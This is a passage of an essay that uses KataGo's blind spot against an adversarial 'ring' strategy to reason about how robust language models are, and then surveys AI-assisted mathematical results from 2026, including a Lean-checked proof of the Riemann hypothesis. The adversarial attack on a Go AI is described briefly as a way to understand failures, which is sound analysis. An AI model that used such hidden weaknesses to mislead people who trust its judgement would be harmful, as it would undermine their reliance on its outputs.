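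The analogy is stronger because language models accept a wider range of inputs than Go programs do. The ring adversary could only place a stone or pass, and it still found positions that KataGo misjudged. A language model accepts almost any text, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are more possible texts of 37 words than the roughly 10¹⁷⁰ possible configurations of a Go board. Most of these texts are nonsense, just as most board configurations would never arise in a sensible game, but developers can test only a tiny fraction of the meaningful ones.

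Failures may also be harder to notice outside games. At the end of a Go game, both sides can see who has won. If a language model gives bad advice or misses a fault in a long document, the mistake may go unnoticed for months, so developers have less chance to correct it.

The Go results are a good reason not to infer a language model's robustness from its average performance. But they help little in predicting which mistakes the model will make, because KataGo's blind spot probably depends on how KataGo was trained.

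### New mathematics compared with move 37

According to the Arabic news site El Balad, The Wall Street Journal marked the anniversary of move 37 with an August 2026 article on how common such inhuman inventiveness had become, mentioning medicine, engineering and programming. Hassabis considers the move a sign that AI was ready for scientific problems. Mathematics is a good field for testing these claims because experts can often determine whether a surprising answer is correct.

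In April 2026 Liam Price, who had no formal training in mathematics, used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1966. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where none divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that people who had worked on the problem began by translating it into probability, but the model solved it without this step. The mathematician Jared Lichtman compared the solution to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention".

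This closely parallels the Go openings that professionals had avoided before AlphaGo, and people understood the new idea just as quickly. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) describes how Lichtman and Nat Sothanaphan rewrote the solution so others could read it. In May, Lichtman, Price, Terence Tao and others published *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), which extends the idea to related problems. They credit the model with the initial proof but wrote and checked the final version themselves.

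Also in May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom writes that people had probably spent most of their effort trying to prove the conjecture. He also cites colleagues' remarks that an expert might have started along the model's path and dismissed it as something that "can never work". That would resemble the mistake of the chess experts who kept returning to the smothered mate and missed a shorter one.

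A third result, from July, depended less on a new way of thinking. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which states that a certain kind of function can always be reversed. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* quotes Andrew Blumberg as saying this was exactly what he would expect of AI, because a machine can check far more polynomials than a person can. The mathematician Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem, told Fortune (2026) that people could check the answer, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Tao supplied part of that story the same month by rebuilding the counterexample from simpler polynomials.

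The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is much harder to understand than move 37. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day, the organisation that develops Lean said it had "full confidence" in the result. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that several versions of the checker exist in different programming languages, so a fault in one is unlikely to be in another.

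Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the Lean checks do not explain the proof. Alpöge says he does not yet understand all of it, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Tao as saying, "We’ve learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." In this respect, the proof resembles a long win from a chess endgame tablebase, which is certainly correct but teaches people very little.

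Some of the difficulty may be temporary. Alpöge first said that a written version was more than 250,000 pages long. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this was a joke and said the real figure was about 60,000 pages, most of them probably unnecessary. *AI #196*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Lean code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A shorter proof is not necessarily clear, but mathematicians have had very little time to study it. Masters also found the queen-against-rook table baffling until Leko worked out a method.

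Unlike Deep Blue's victories, the proof also came as a surprise. Tao had suggested a month earlier that people and AI might prove the hypothesis by 2050, and some forecasters had expected it to stand until 2035. People could judge Deep Blue's chances from its earlier games, but there is no such record for an unsolved problem. The idea of Vingean uncertainty is that we can predict success better than method, but here experts predicted neither. The proof also owes a lot to Alpöge, who had prepared for the problem for years and guided Claude's work, so it does not show what Claude could have done alone.

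### Uneven ability in language models

Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis but could not write a readable account of the proof. Alpöge called its attempt an "unreadable travesty of 'slop'". A human mathematician who found a proof this important could normally explain at least its main ideas.

Other evidence of uneven ability is weaker. In *AI #197* on thezvi, the blogger finds OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent but less useful in many ways, though this is one user's impression. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems while struggling to plan a wedding, but it does not report a test.

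These examples count against the genius picture because they combine extraordinary ability with weakness at much easier tasks. But not all of them are blind spots like KataGo's. Anyone can see that a text is unreadable, whereas KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent when it was about to lose its ring. In a closer parallel, Castelvecchi reports that mathematicians often ask language models to check proofs, and the models miss many errors and report others that don't exist. Such mistakes can mislead someone who trusts a model's judgement because of its other mathematical results.

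Some limits of language models have disappeared quickly. In May 2026, Castelvecchi reported that models could produce proofs of at most three or four pages, and Thang Luong of Google DeepMind said that a hundred pages was still beyond them. Six months later, with help from expert guidance and Lean, Alpöge and Claude had a proof that would fill about 60,000 pages. But KataGo's trouble with rings persisted as the program became stronger. A weakness caused by too little ability may therefore disappear with the next model, while one that training rarely exposes can survive many improvements.
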